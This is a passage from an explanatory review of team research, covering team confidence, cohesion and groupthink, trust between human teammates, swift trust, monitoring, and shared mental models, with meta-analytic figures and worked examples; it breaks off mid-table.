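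Pearce and colleagues (2002), in *Confidence at the Group Level of Analysis*, found a different result for potency. In 71 change management teams at an American car firm, potency and effectiveness predicted each other over time. Some of the effectiveness ratings came from team leaders and outsiders. Others came from the members and, unlike the bank's revenue figures, could be biased, because members may rate their team's work highly for the same reason they are confident in it.

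Even a study that follows teams over time leaves room for other explanations of a link between confidence and later performance. A good new manager could raise a team's confidence in March and its revenues in September. Members also know things that the team's past results do not show, such as having just solved a problem that held them back, so their confidence may be a well-informed forecast of performance without being a cause of it.

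Random assignment deals with both problems, because the researcher decides who becomes confident. In *The impact of collective efficacy beliefs on effort and persistence* (1999), Greenlees, Graydon and Maynard put each of 22 participants in a team with two confederates working for the researchers. The teams rode three time trials on exercise bikes, and after the first one the researchers assigned each participant to a high or low team efficacy condition. This design can show that confidence affects effort, but because each team had only one real participant, the researchers manipulated one person's belief rather than a belief shared by the team. An experiment that raised the confidence of randomly chosen teams would be a better test.

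### Confidence that comes too early

Goncalo and colleagues argue that building a team's confidence on the first day can backfire, because a team that feels sure of success may skip the arguments it needs to have about how to organise the work. They call these arguments process conflict and measured them with questions such as how often members disagreed about "who should do what".

Researchers measured the confidence of 42 student teams three weeks into a project and again just before the deadline. When they entered both measures into one regression, early confidence predicted a lower grade (β = −.35) and late confidence predicted a higher one (β = .40). The coefficients are standardized, so a team one standard deviation more confident at the start would be expected to score about a third of a standard deviation lower, other things being equal.

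The main study surveyed 72 teams five times, roughly a week apart, starting about a week after the teams had formed. The teams received no feedback until the final grade. Teams that were more confident in the first survey reported less process conflict, meaning arguments over who should do what, in the second (β = −.18). More process conflict at that point predicted a better grade (β = .53), but by the last week it predicted a lower one (β = −.37). Early confidence did not reduce personal friction or disagreement about the content of the work.

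The practical effect is small. Multiplying the two paths gives −.18 × .53 ≈ −.10, and the standard deviation of the grades was 3.57 marks, so a much more confident start would lower a team's grade by about a third of a mark out of 100 through reduced process conflict.

Early confidence on its own was also almost unrelated to the grade, with correlations of .08 in the first study and −.03 in the main one. The negative effect appears only when late confidence is held constant, meaning that among teams that ended up equally confident, those that started out less confident earned better grades. This fits the idea that early confidence does harm, but it fits just as well with growing confidence being a sign that a project is going well.

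Goncalo and colleagues call these teams overconfident, and the main study allows a rough test of that claim by comparing the teams' confidence with their results. The average grade was 92.6, so a typical team reached only five of the nine marks for which students had rated their confidence. If we read the ratings as probabilities, a team that knew how it would do should have averaged about 55. The students averaged 83 in the first survey and 87 in the last. Most teams were therefore too confident throughout, including at the end, when more confidence went with better grades.

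Early confidence does not always harm how a team works. *Collective Efficacy and Aspects of Shared Mental Models as Predictors of Performance* reports that student groups with higher team efficacy early in the semester later held more similar and more accurate views of their work. Goncalo and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to debate how they will do the work while the plan is still easy to change. They do not recommend lowering anyone's confidence.

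### Confidence and its costs

Confidence can improve one result while worsening another. *Antecedents and Consequences of Group Potency* (De Jong et al., 2005) studied 60 self-managing teams in retail banking. Customers rated the service of high-potency teams more highly, but those teams were less profitable. Perhaps they spent more time on each customer, which pleases the customer but costs the bank money. Measuring only one of these results would have given a misleading picture of whether potency is good for the bank.

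When members agreed more about their team's potency, potency had a larger benefit for service quality and a smaller drawback. Agreement therefore made a difference beyond the average level of confidence, which is some of the evidence needed to treat potency as a property of the team. However, the later bank study weakens the case for the benefit, because customers' ratings predicted potency there but potency did not predict the ratings.

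Rapp, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Team Goal Monitoring in the Curvilinear Relationship*, tested whether there can simply be too much confidence. They collected data on the effort and sales of 153 technology sales teams and found a curved relation, in which more team efficacy helps up to a point and then starts to hurt. The shape of the curve depended on how the teams monitored their goals. A simple equation for such a curve is

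performance = a + bE − cE²

where E is team efficacy and b and c are positive. Performance peaks at E = b/(2c). For example, if b is 6 and c is 1, extra confidence helps until E reaches 3 and hurts from then on.

A curve like this is compatible with the positive correlations in the meta-analyses. If most teams are to the left of the peak, a straight line fitted to all of them will slope upwards, even though the most confident teams would do better if they were a little less confident. The peak may also differ between kinds of work. A relay team about to race has little left to plan, whereas a team designing a bridge can benefit from a member who doubts that the design is safe.

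### How potency emerges

A new team's confidence need not come from its work. In the main study by Goncalo and colleagues, ethnically mixed teams were less confident than others in the first survey (β = −.25), but the effect had disappeared a week later. The researchers suggest that people initially judge a team by what they can see and revise that judgement as they get to know one another. Support from the organisation also matters. In *Effects of Organizational Support on Potency in Work Teams*, a study of 39 teams, teams with more of this support had higher potency, apparently because it helped members work together well.

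Woodley and colleagues followed potency for longer, in 77 teams of first-year engineering students who were designing a device for people with disabilities. The 337 students rated their teams after two, five and eight months.

| | 2 months | 5 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average potency (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 4.06 | 3.97 |
| Standard deviation between teams | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| ICC(1) | .27 | .35 | .37 |
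| Correlation with the project grade | .14 | .35 | .32 |

Potency fell slightly, by an estimated 0.07 points per survey. Woodley and colleagues attribute this to the end of a honeymoon period in which members overestimated their new team. The averages do not fit that explanation very well, because they did not change between the second and fifth months, when the honeymoon should have been wearing off.

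The evidence that potency became a property of the teams is better. In the consensus emergence model, the unexplained variation in members' ratings shrank by about a tenth from one survey to the next (δ = −0.11), while the differences between teams grew. Members were coming to agree on a level of confidence specific to their own team, as one would expect if that confidence came from their work together.

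Teams with a higher starting level of potency earned better grades, by about ten marks for each point on the five-point scale, while the change in potency over the year had no detectable effect. This may not conflict with the finding by Goncalo and colleagues that teams do better when they begin with doubts and gain confidence. The "starting level" is an estimate that draws on all three surveys, and ratings from the first survey alone correlated only weakly with the grade. The first survey also came after two months of regular meetings, compared with about a week in the main study by Goncalo and colleagues. After a week, confidence may reflect little more than who is in the team, but after two months it can already reflect how the team works.

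## Cohesion

Cohesion is members' commitment to the team's task or to one another. A team can lack it and still expect to succeed. Researchers have studied cohesion since the mid-twentieth century and still disagree about whether it is one thing or several.

### From forces to commitments

In 1950 the social psychologist Leon Festinger described cohesion as the sum of the "forces which are acting on the members to stay in a group". *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995) reports that most later research accepted this description. It is very broad, however. An office team whose members would all lose their pensions by resigning would count as cohesive, even if they couldn't stand the work or one another.

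Festinger, Schachter and Back also named three sources of these forces: attraction to the other members, commitment to the task, and pride in the group's status. A year later Schachter argued that more cohesion would have the same consequences whichever source it came from. Most researchers followed him, although some early studies found that the three sources were not closely correlated.

Researchers treated cohesion as a single thing but measured it in different ways. In 1989 Mudrack looked up 25 studies that an earlier reviewer had used to conclude that cohesion had no clear relation to performance. He found 23, and in 15 of those the researchers had not specifically tried to measure cohesion.

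Newer definitions mention the task and the people separately. Carron and Brawley, quoted in *Ain't Too Proud to Beg!*, define cohesion as a group's tendency to stay united in pursuit of its goals "and/or" to satisfy its members' emotional needs. *Exploring employees' beliefs regarding the potential benefits of virtual worlds* contrasts Forsyth, who keeps cohesion as one concept and treats liking and shared goals as conditions that produce it, with Salas and colleagues, who call for at least two dimensions, task cohesion and social cohesion.

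### Friends without a task, strangers with one

If commitment to either the task or one another is enough to make a team cohesive, then four close friends who take a university course together would be a cohesive team, though they enjoy every meeting and do almost nothing for the project. So would four rescue workers who have never met but fly to a city after an earthquake and dig for two days to reach survivors.

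A questionnaire that combines the two commitments into one score hides the difference between them. If the friends average 5 out of 5 on liking and 1 on the task, and the rescuers average 1 on liking and 5 on the task, both teams get a cohesion score of 3, as does a team that is lukewarm about both. Scoring task and social cohesion separately avoids this problem, which is a good reason to prefer the view of Salas and colleagues.

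The friends' bond may still affect their work, because people who want to stay in a group tend to do what its members expect. In a 1951 experiment, Schachter and colleagues passed participants notes that seemed to come from their teammates. When the notes asked them to work more slowly, members of cohesive groups complied more than others did. So if the friends expect little of one another, their closeness could hold back the one member who wants a good mark.

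The rescuers were already committed when they arrived, so their commitment starts as an input, like the expectations that members bring to any new team. It becomes a state of the team once working together sustains it, for instance when each rescuer keeps digging through the second night because the others do.

### Cohesion, trust and identification

Cohesion is how attached members are to one another, whereas trust is how much they will risk on someone whose actions they cannot monitor or control. Two climbers may dislike each other and still trust each other's knots, while friends on holiday may be devoted to one another but unwilling to let a friend who often loses things carry the passports.

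A person identifies with a team when they regard membership as part of who they are. A nurse can identify with the night shift, and feel ashamed when it makes a mistake, even if she dislikes her colleagues and hopes for a transfer. *The effects of local socio-political events on group cohesion*, a study of online far-right communities, treats identification as one of the causes of cohesion. On this account, conflict with a rival group makes members more aware of their shared identity, which draws them together.

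Group pride is harder to separate from identification. The statement "I am proud to belong to this team" would suit a questionnaire on either. Cohesion also overlaps with satisfaction in practice. *Ain't Too Proud to Beg!* set out to analyse the two separately but combined them after the initial results.

### The link with performance

Mullen and Copper pooled 66 tests of the link between cohesion and performance, from 49 papers covering 8,702 people. The average correlation, weighted by sample size, was .25, and 61 of the 66 tests were positive. The average was .25 in studies that measured cohesion and .22 in experiments that created it. The experiments suggest that cohesion has some effect on performance, although success also makes teams more cohesive. The link between cohesion and performance grew stronger over ten weeks among the 57 student teams in *Modeling reciprocal team cohesion-performance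 relationships* (2015).

The link between cohesion and performance varied with the kind of group. Among studies that measured cohesion, the average correlation was .54 for sports teams, .23 for military groups, .20 for other existing groups and .16 for groups that researchers put together for the study. Mullen and Copper suggest that standards of excellence may be clearest in sport. That could explain the higher correlation there, but that figure comes from only eight tests. The link was also stronger in smaller groups.

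Cohesion seems to be more strongly linked to performance when members have to coordinate closely, as in hockey, than when they act separately, as in a shooting team, whose members fire one at a time. Beal, Cohen and colleagues (2003) found this pattern in *Cohesion and performance in groups*. Mullen and Copper found no significant difference, with average correlations of .25 for groups whose work required a lot of interaction and .22 for the rest, and concluded that cohesion does not work by making coordination smoother. The 2003 result seems the better guide, because Mullen and Copper sorted groups into just two classes and had only 13 tests in the class with little interaction.

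### Behaviour and outcomes

Beal and colleagues also separated performance behaviour (what members do) from performance outcomes (the results). Cohesion had a corrected correlation of .30 with behaviour and .17 with outcomes.

The most likely reason is that outcomes also depend on things the team does not control. A cohesive firefighting crew may share information promptly and help whoever is overloaded, but if the wind turns, it will lose houses anyway. If cohesion is related to outcomes only through behaviour, the correlations should multiply:

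r(cohesion, outcome) = r(cohesion, behaviour) × r(behaviour, outcome)

With the figures from Beal and colleagues, .17 = .30 × r(behaviour, outcome), so the correlation between behaviour and outcome would have to be about .57. That is plausible for work in which good teamwork helps a great deal but does not fully determine the result. Because .57 is inferred rather than measured, the calculation shows only that the gap could arise in this way.

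Ratings may also contribute to the gap. Observers usually have to judge behaviour, and they may overrate a crew's teamwork when they see that its members get on well. They are less likely to make that mistake when counting houses. If ratings are biased in this way, .30 is somewhat too high.

Cohesion was also more closely related to efficiency than to effectiveness. Effectiveness measures are based only on what a team produces, whereas efficiency measures compare that output with a standard, such as the time or material used. Some efficiency measures also adjust for a team's circumstances, which may partly explain the stronger correlation. For example, a sales team in a poor district will have low revenue however well it works, but a quota set for that district makes the comparison with other teams fairer.

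### Which kind of cohesion matters

Members of a cohesive team may work hard for the sake of teammates they like, because they care about the task, or because they are proud to belong to a successful group. Knowing which of these drives performance would help a manager choose between paying for a weekend away and making the work more interesting.

Mullen and Copper rated how much each study's questionnaire or experimental method involved liking, task commitment and pride. They then tested whether studies that emphasised one of these components found a stronger link between cohesion and performance. The table gives the correlation between each component's rating and the strength of that link, with the other two components held constant.

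| Component | Studies that created cohesion | Studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal attraction | .03 | .04 |
| Task commitment | .23 | .20 |
| Group pride | .18 | −.04 |

They concluded that task commitment is the component that matters and that building friendships or pride is unlikely to improve performance. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The figure of .23 was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the test is indirect because it compares whole studies, which may also have differed in their teams or tasks.

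Using newer meta-analytic methods, Beal and colleagues found instead that attraction, task commitment and pride were each independently related to performance. In their 2019 review, Mathieu and colleagues combined two more recent meta-analyses and also found a larger role for liking, reporting corrected correlations of .30 for task cohesion and .26 for social cohesion. The correlation for task cohesion is still higher, but the difference is too small to justify ignoring how members feel about one another.

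The same review gives a correlation of .21 for cohesion as a whole, lower than the figure for either part. But the three figures come from different sets of studies. The overall figure combines the work of Beal and colleagues with a meta-analysis of innovation, so the higher correlations for the parts may not be due to splitting cohesion.

The largest of these meta-analyses looks at how researchers measure cohesion. Grossman, Nolan and colleagues (2022), in *The team cohesion-performance relationship*, pooled 195 samples with a combined sample size of 12,023. They found stronger links with performance for measures that were closer to what a team does:

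| Choice | Stronger link | Weaker link |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of cohesion | Task | Social |
| Whom the question is about | The team, as in "We are committed to this project" | The person answering, as in "I am committed to this project" |
| What the question is about | Behaviour, as in "We stay late to help one another" | Attitudes, as in "We like one another" |

The differences were larger when the measure of performance was further from the team's activity. Grossman and colleagues also found that group pride predicted performance better than they had expected, which is another reason not to dismiss it. The features of modern teams changed the overall link between cohesion and performance, and in some settings the more distant measures of cohesion predicted performance as well as the closer ones.

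These results do not mean that researchers should always ask about behaviour. Staying late to help a teammate is a team process, so a cohesion questionnaire full of such items has the same problem as measures of transactive memory that include coordination. This problem may not matter to a researcher who only wants to predict how well a team will do.

Cohesion also matters for reasons other than performance. *The Role of Cohesion and Productivity Norms in Performance and Social Effectiveness* points out that the meta-analyses leave out a group's social effectiveness. In 1952 Van Zelst reported that carpenters and masons on a housing development were more satisfied once they worked with people they liked, which would benefit them even if they built no faster.

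### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) that cohesion can damage a group's judgement. His best-known example was the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers supported although some of them had doubts. Janis did not think that cohesion was enough to cause such a failure. His argument has roughly four premises:

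1. Members of a cohesive group value one another's approval, so they are reluctant to object.
2. This reluctance becomes a drive for agreement when the group is cut off from outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no set procedure for comparing options, or it is under stress.
3. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who dissents, and mistake silence for consent.
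4. As a result, the group considers too few options, overlooks risks and makes a worse decision.

Schachter's experiment with the notes supports the idea that cohesive groups have more influence over their members, but this influence doesn't necessarily stop members from speaking up. When Leana (1985) tested Janis's model with 52 groups of students, members of the less cohesive groups held back more information. People who feel secure in a group may find it easier to disagree, since one objection is unlikely to end a friendship.

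The evidence for the leader's role is stronger. Flowers (1977) trained leaders to be either open or closed to discussion and assigned them to groups of acquaintances or strangers. Groups with closed leaders proposed fewer solutions, but whether the members knew one another made no difference. Leana also found that directive leaders reduced the number of options their groups discussed. A leader who pushes a favourite option therefore seems to narrow the discussion whether or not the group is cohesive, whereas Janis's argument implies that the damage should be worse in cohesive groups.

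In experiments, cohesion has both harmed and helped groups under stress. Turner and colleagues (1992) made groups cohesive by giving them a shared name and having members talk about what they had in common. When these groups also faced a threat to their image, they made poorer decisions. Zaccaro and colleagues (1995) varied task cohesion, or commitment to the task, in 46 three-person teams that had to choose sites for oil drilling. Under time pressure, teams with high task cohesion did better than those with low. The results may differ because the studies used different kinds of stress, but the type of cohesion may also matter. A member who cares more about finding oil than about the group's image has more reason to mention a flaw in the plan than to hide it.

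It is also unclear how much a lack of disagreement harms decisions. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite experiments in which teams decided better when members had disagreed beforehand. They also suggest that the value of disagreement depends on the task, because it can produce new ideas when the problem is unfamiliar but tends to disrupt routine work that already has a good procedure. The 2019 review by Mathieu and colleagues reports a corrected correlation of .00 between disagreement about the task and performance across all kinds of teams. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for a decision like the Bay of Pigs than for most of what teams do.

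Mullen and three colleagues combined the experiments in a 1994 meta-analysis of cohesion and decision quality. Groups tended to make worse decisions when their cohesion rested on liking and better ones when it rested on commitment to the task. This supports a narrower claim than Janis's: cohesion can harm a group's judgement when it is based on friendship, especially under the other conditions he described.

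Janis's own cases fit the narrower claim. Many of the advisers who had supported the Bay of Pigs invasion also helped Kennedy through the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, which Janis counted as a success. By then Kennedy had changed how they worked. He stayed away from some meetings, brought in outside experts and encouraged members to challenge one another. The comparison is weak evidence because Janis knew how both decisions had turned out when he analysed them, but it gives little reason to think the advisers would have done better if they had been less close.

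## Trust between human teammates

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other person will do something important. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A surgeon who closes a wound because a nurse says that all the swabs are out could harm the patient if the nurse has miscounted. The surgeon trusts the nurse if she is willing to close without recounting them.

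The definition covers only relationships with an identifiable party who seems to act by choice. For example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather in this sense.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier authors had proposed as many as ten characteristics that make a person seem trustworthy, which Mayer and colleagues reduced to three. Ability is skill in a particular area, so an analyst may deserve trust with a set of figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to help the other person for reasons other than personal gain, as a mentor does for a protégé. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so consistency is not enough, because someone can be consistently selfish.

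A lack of ability, honesty or goodwill can undermine trust. Suppose an employee is deciding whether to tell a senior colleague about a mistake. If the colleague is able and honest but has no attachment to the employee, he may use the information in whatever way helps the company most. If he is kind but doesn't understand the company's politics, he may tell the wrong person and damage the employee's career.

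It is harder to predict whether an employee will trust a manager who is always generous to them but treats other people badly. The employee may wonder how long the generosity will last. Mayer and colleagues think trust in this case depends partly on the employee's propensity to trust, a general readiness to trust people that differs from person to person. This propensity matters most when people know nothing about each other.

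Mayer and colleagues also expected integrity to matter early in a relationship, since people can learn about it from others, and benevolence to matter more as people get to know each other. Their paper proposed a model but reported no data. Costa, Fulmer and Anderson (2018), in *Trust in work teams*, reviewed the later research and found that few studies had tested the whole model, particularly in teams. The results they report fit the prediction about timing. Ability and integrity had the most influence on trust in temporary teams, and benevolence was an important source of trust between people with strong ties.

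Researchers also commonly divide trust into cognitive trust, which rests on evidence that someone is competent and reliable, and affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond. Costa and colleagues cite research suggesting that cognitive trust comes first and may matter more for a team's performance.

### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

Trust is an attitude, and holding it costs nothing. The danger comes from acting on it. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person takes a risk on someone when

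trust > perceived risk

Perceived risk here covers everything about the situation except the other person, such as how much there is to lose. A supervisor may trust an employee a good deal and still handle the firm's largest account herself, because losing it would ruin the firm. A nurse who doesn't trust the only doctor on duty has to call him anyway. A researcher who inferred trust from how often people rely on one another would get both cases wrong.

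People can also cooperate without trusting each other. Two office rivals may share their data because their manager would punish either one for withholding it. This looks like trust, but the manager's surveillance has removed most of the risk, and the sharing may stop when she leaves. A person can also be predictable without being trusted. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, his staff know what he will do, so they keep bad news from him.

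Psychological safety, unlike trust, concerns how the team will react to a member's own questions and mistakes. A junior doctor may trust a consultant to perform a difficult operation but be afraid to ask her a question. He may also feel free to ask anything in a friendly team that includes someone he would not trust to operate.

### From one colleague to the whole team

Mayer and colleagues did not design their model to explain mutual trust. Costa and colleagues therefore distinguish interpersonal trust, between two members, from team trust, which members share and which concerns the team as a whole. Many researchers assume that team trust has the same components as interpersonal trust.

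That assumption can hide large differences in trust within a team. The firefighting crew from earlier has a commander, a spotter and two drivers, and each may trust the other three to different degrees, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 separate attitudes. Suppose that in one crew all twelve are 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A second crew has the same average if the commander and the drivers trust one another at 5 and the spotter trusts all three of them at 5, but each of them trusts the spotter at only 1.

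Trust in the second crew varies from one pair to another. It is also one-sided, because the spotter trusts people who do not trust him. The drivers will keep checking the wind themselves, and the spotter may not understand why.

A questionnaire could easily miss this. If members rated their trust in "my teammates", the commander and the drivers might average their attitudes (5, 5 and 1) and give a 4, while the spotter would give a 5. Ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5 give an r_wg of 0.88, so by the usual rule of thumb the crew would count as having a shared, high level of trust. Researchers would have to ask each member about each of the others to find the problem.

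The spread of trust within a team seems to matter for performance. In *Beyond shared perceptions of trust and monitoring in teams*, De Jong and Dirks (2012) found in two studies that differences within a team changed how its average trust was related to its performance. According to Costa and colleagues, higher average trust improved performance only in teams where these differences were small. The spread of potency in the retail banking teams likewise made a difference beyond the average level.

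Less is known about how feeling trusted or distrusted affects a person. *Felt trust*, a review of 121 studies of people's perceptions of being trusted, found major problems in the studies' definitions, measures and methods. So although one-sided trust plausibly affects people like the spotter, its effects are not well established.

### How strongly trust is related to performance

*Trust and team performance* (de Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016), the largest meta-analysis discussed here, pooled 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a corrected correlation of .30 between trust within the team and performance. Trust was therefore associated with about 9 per cent of the variance in performance, somewhat less than team efficacy was.

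As with confidence, the correlation could arise because success makes members trust one another. The link held when the researchers controlled for the team's past performance and, separately or together, such controls can leave very different amounts of a correlation standing. The usual formula for the correlation between trust (T) and performance (P) with past performance (X) held constant is

r = (r_TP − r_TX × r_PX) / √[(1 − r_TX²)(1 − r_PX²)]

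As a hypothetical example, if past performance correlated at .40 with trust and at .50 with present performance, controlling for it would reduce the correlation of .30 between trust and present performance to about .13. If past performance correlated at only .20 with trust, about .24 would remain. A link that holds after controls may therefore be much weaker than .30.

The link held for both cognitive and affective trust. It also held when de Jong and colleagues controlled for the team's trust in its leader, so it is not just a by-product of trusting the leader. It was stronger in teams whose members depended more on one another, differed more in their skills, or differed more in authority. Members of such teams are more exposed to one another's actions and less able to do one another's jobs, so it makes sense that trust would matter more there.

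Morrissette (2020), in *Trust and performance in business teams*, objected that earlier work had treated whole organisations, such as schools, as teams and had counted satisfaction and innovativeness as performance. The objection is reasonable, but the link between trust and performance does not seem to depend on such cases. Morrissette's *Team trust and team performance* included only real teams in education and business, 5,582 in all, and found a corrected correlation of .40.

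However, results differed widely between the 84 studies in that analysis. The test for such differences gave Q = 385.30, whereas chance alone would give about 83. About 78 per cent of the variation between the results therefore exceeded what chance would produce ((385.30 − 83) / 385.30). This makes the average a poor guide to any particular team, and it is more useful to ask which teams benefit most from trust.

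Breuer, Hüffmeier and Hertel (2016), in *Does trust matter more in virtual teams?*, examined two conditions that should change how much risk members run. One was virtuality, meaning how far members work together through technology rather than face to face. The other was whether the team documented its interactions. Their meta-analysis covered 1,850 teams and 12,615 people, and found a corrected correlation of .33 between trust and effectiveness in general. The correlations with performance varied:

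| Kind of team | Corrected correlation with performance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual | .33 | 11% |
| Face-to-face | .22 | 5% |
| Interactions not documented | .29 | 8% |
| Interactions documented | .20 | 4% |

Both differences fit the definition of trust. Someone who works in another city cannot see whether a colleague has started on the task, so she has to rely more on trust. If the team records who promised what, she risks less by relying on him, and the team can manage with less trust. Breuer and colleagues recommend documentation as a complement to building trust, particularly in virtual teams.

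Although the link is stronger in virtual teams, Costa and colleagues report that trust takes longer to develop in these teams because members need more time to exchange social information. It can eventually reach the level of face-to-face teams. Trust in virtual teams may therefore be lowest at the start of a project, when it would be most useful.

### Swift trust

Many temporary teams do not have time to build trust gradually. The crew that assembles for an emergency operation may never have worked together, yet its members hand one another instruments and drugs from the first minute. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) introduced the term "swift trust" for this early willingness to rely on one another. It rests on expectations that members bring from outside the team, mostly about roles. An anaesthetist trusts a scrub nurse she has never met because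 she knows what scrub nurses do and how they train.

Meyerson and colleagues proposed that trust develops faster when members deal with one another as holders of roles rather than as individuals, and that blurred roles or inconsistent behaviour reduce it. They also expected it to develop faster when the pool of workers is small. One likely reason is that reputation affects future work, since a camera operator who lets down one film crew in a small town may not find another. They thought swift trust was most likely when members depend on one another moderately. Members who hardly depend on one another have little need to trust, while those who depend on one another completely may need more than a stranger's role as a basis for trust.

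Members of such teams also act before they have proof that they can trust each other. *How to create trust quickly* (Kroeger, Racko and Burchell, 2021) quotes Meyerson and colleagues' observation that "people often act as if trust were in place". Acting this way can make the trust justified, because people whose colleagues treat them as reliable have a reason to be reliable. But members still need to check whether the team can handle the risks it takes. A team can make this easier by giving everyone a meaningful task early on, so that the others see how well each person fills their role. Once the work has confirmed or changed the members' expectations, swift trust becomes a state of the team as well as an input.

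Studies of virtual teams partly support the theory. Costa and colleagues cite work by Jarvenpaa and others in which members' roles and general disposition to trust shaped early trust, while knowledge of particular teammates influenced trust later. Jarvenpaa and Leidner (1999) concluded that swift trust lasted only as long as members communicated enthusiastically. Silence is hard to interpret in a virtual team, because a colleague who hasn't replied for two days may be working hard on the project or may have forgotten it.

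Kroeger and colleagues surveyed 172 project managers to compare seven possible bases of swift trust. Those related to the team's composition had the strongest effects. Reputation and institutional information, such as qualifications, had much weaker effects, and actions intended to build trust quickly were largely irrelevant. This counts against the idea that acting as if trust existed helps to create it. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding on enthusiasm, because what starts trust may differ from what maintains it.

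A survey of managers can better show what tends to accompany swift trust than what causes it. Carter and colleagues found that early ratings of trust are also unreliable.

### When trust replaces checking

One of the main benefits of trust is that team members can spend less time checking one another's work, but this can also be a drawback. Claus Langfred (2004) studied self-managing teams, which organise their own work, and found that teams performed worse when they combined high trust and little monitoring with high individual autonomy, meaning each member's freedom to decide how to do their own part. According to WashU's *Too much trust could actually be bad for business, study finds*, at the end of four months the students in the teams answered questionnaires about how they felt about one another.

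The harm comes from combining trust with autonomy. Members with little autonomy work on the same things and see one another's mistakes even if nobody sets out to check. When each member works alone, they find one another's mistakes only by looking for them, and people who trust one another may feel that looking is unnecessary or even insulting. Two members may also do good work on parts that do not fit together.

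Suppose four students each write one section of a report, and each section has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious error. If nobody checks the sections, the chance that the report contains at least one serious error is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. If a teammate reads each section and catches 80 per cent of the errors, the chance falls to 2 per cent for each section and about 8 per cent for the whole report. Checking takes time, so it isn't always worthwhile, but here it would be unless it were very slow.

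Students reported their feelings at the end, so their results could have affected their answers. But this makes it hard to explain the finding, because a team that is doing badly would normally be expected to trust less. The finding is also compatible with the positive correlations in the meta-analyses. Most teams may gain more from easier cooperation than they lose from missed errors, while trusting teams whose members work separately may benefit less from cooperation and be hurt more by missed errors.

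Langfred concluded that all teams need some monitoring. Whether monitoring damages trust depends on what it means to the team. Mayer and colleagues treat it as a sign that trust is missing. They describe a spiral in which a supervisor watches an employee closely, the employee takes this as distrust and cheats when he can, and the supervisor then watches him more closely. Other researchers have found that monitoring and trust can support each other. In one study cited by Costa and colleagues, the two were negatively related at the start of a project but positively related in the middle and at the end.

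Costa and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether members expect to be monitored. Flight attendants check one another as part of the job, so a check implies nothing about the person. In a self-managing team, where nobody has agreed to be checked, the same check can look like an accusation. A team that wants both trust and monitoring would therefore benefit from agreeing on the checks at the start, before anyone has made a mistake.

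### Breach and repair

When a colleague lets someone down, the damage to trust depends on the perceived reason. Mayer and colleagues propose that the outcome of trusting a person changes later trust indirectly, by changing beliefs about that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Suppose a manager gives an employee a task her reputation depends on, and he does it badly. If she thinks he lacked the skill, she may still trust him with other tasks. If she thinks he didn't care what happened to her, or lied about his progress, she has reason to doubt him on almost everything.

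Circumstances can also excuse a breach of trust. Staff may question a middle manager's integrity when he suddenly reverses a decision, then stop when they learn that his superiors ordered the reversal.

Researchers disagree about whether the distrust that can follow a serious breach is the low end of a single scale of trust or a separate attitude. Lewicki and colleagues are among those who treat it as separate. On their view, a person with low trust doesn't expect much good from a colleague, while a person with distrust expects harm and takes precautions against it. Costa and colleagues note that research on teams has mostly overlooked the question. The distinction matters for repairing trust, because someone who has stopped expecting harm may still not expect any good.

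Low trust can also sustain itself. In research by Simons and Peterson (2000), low trust led to personal conflict, which made members defensive and less willing to share information, lowering trust further. In *The downside of self-management* (2007), Langfred argued that self-managing teams may unintentionally respond to conflict by reorganising their work inefficiently.

The model of Mayer and colleagues suggests another reason trust is slow to recover. Suppose a manager's trust in an employee falls from 6 to 3, and she rates the risk of giving him an important account at 5 on the same scale. Because the risk now exceeds her trust, she stops giving him such accounts. He then has no chance to show that he can handle them, and her trust stays at 3. But if the risk of a small account is only 2, she may give him that, and a good result could raise her trust enough for a slightly larger one.

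She could instead give him the important account and watch him closely, which would also reduce the risk. But she might then attribute his good work to the supervision. Mayer and colleagues warn that strong controls can inhibit trust for this reason. A small task that the employee does unsupervised may therefore restore more trust than a large one done under constant watch.

The best field evidence for the mechanism comes from a study of trust in management. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed employees for 14 months, including a nine-month quasi-experiment, a comparison without full random assignment. Introducing an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable raised their trust in top management, and the effect was explained by how they perceived management's ability, benevolence and integrity. The study supports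 the idea that trust rises when people see evidence of these qualities. However, it did not test whether making amends restores trust after a breach, and employees may find it easier to revise their opinion of distant managers than to forgive a teammate who lied to them.

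## Shared mental models and knowing who knows what

Team members have a shared mental model when they organise their knowledge of the task or the team in compatible ways. For example, a surgeon who trusts a nurse's swab count also has to know that counting is the nurse's job, and the nurse has to know that the surgeon will wait for the count before closing the wound. If both know this, they don't need to discuss it during the operation.

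Psychologists first used the term "mental model" for the organised knowledge that a person can use to describe, explain and predict how something works. For example, a driver with a good mental model of her car can predict that it will take longer to stop on a wet road. In 1990 Cannon-Bowers and Salas extended the idea to teams to explain why expert teams can often coordinate without talking. They suggested that members who understand the work in compatible ways can predict what their teammates will do. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, add that this ability should matter most in urgent or unfamiliar situations, when members have no time to agree on a plan.

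### From four models to two

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in 1993 that a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four mental models. The examples in the table come from the firefighting crew with a commander, a spotter and two drivers.

| Model | What members understand | Example | Later grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The technology they use | Only one person can speak on the radio at a time | Task |
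| Task | Procedures, strategies and conditions | If the wind turns, the fire will reach the village sooner | Task |
| Team interaction | Responsibilities, norms and patterns of communication | The spotter reports the wind every two minutes | Team |
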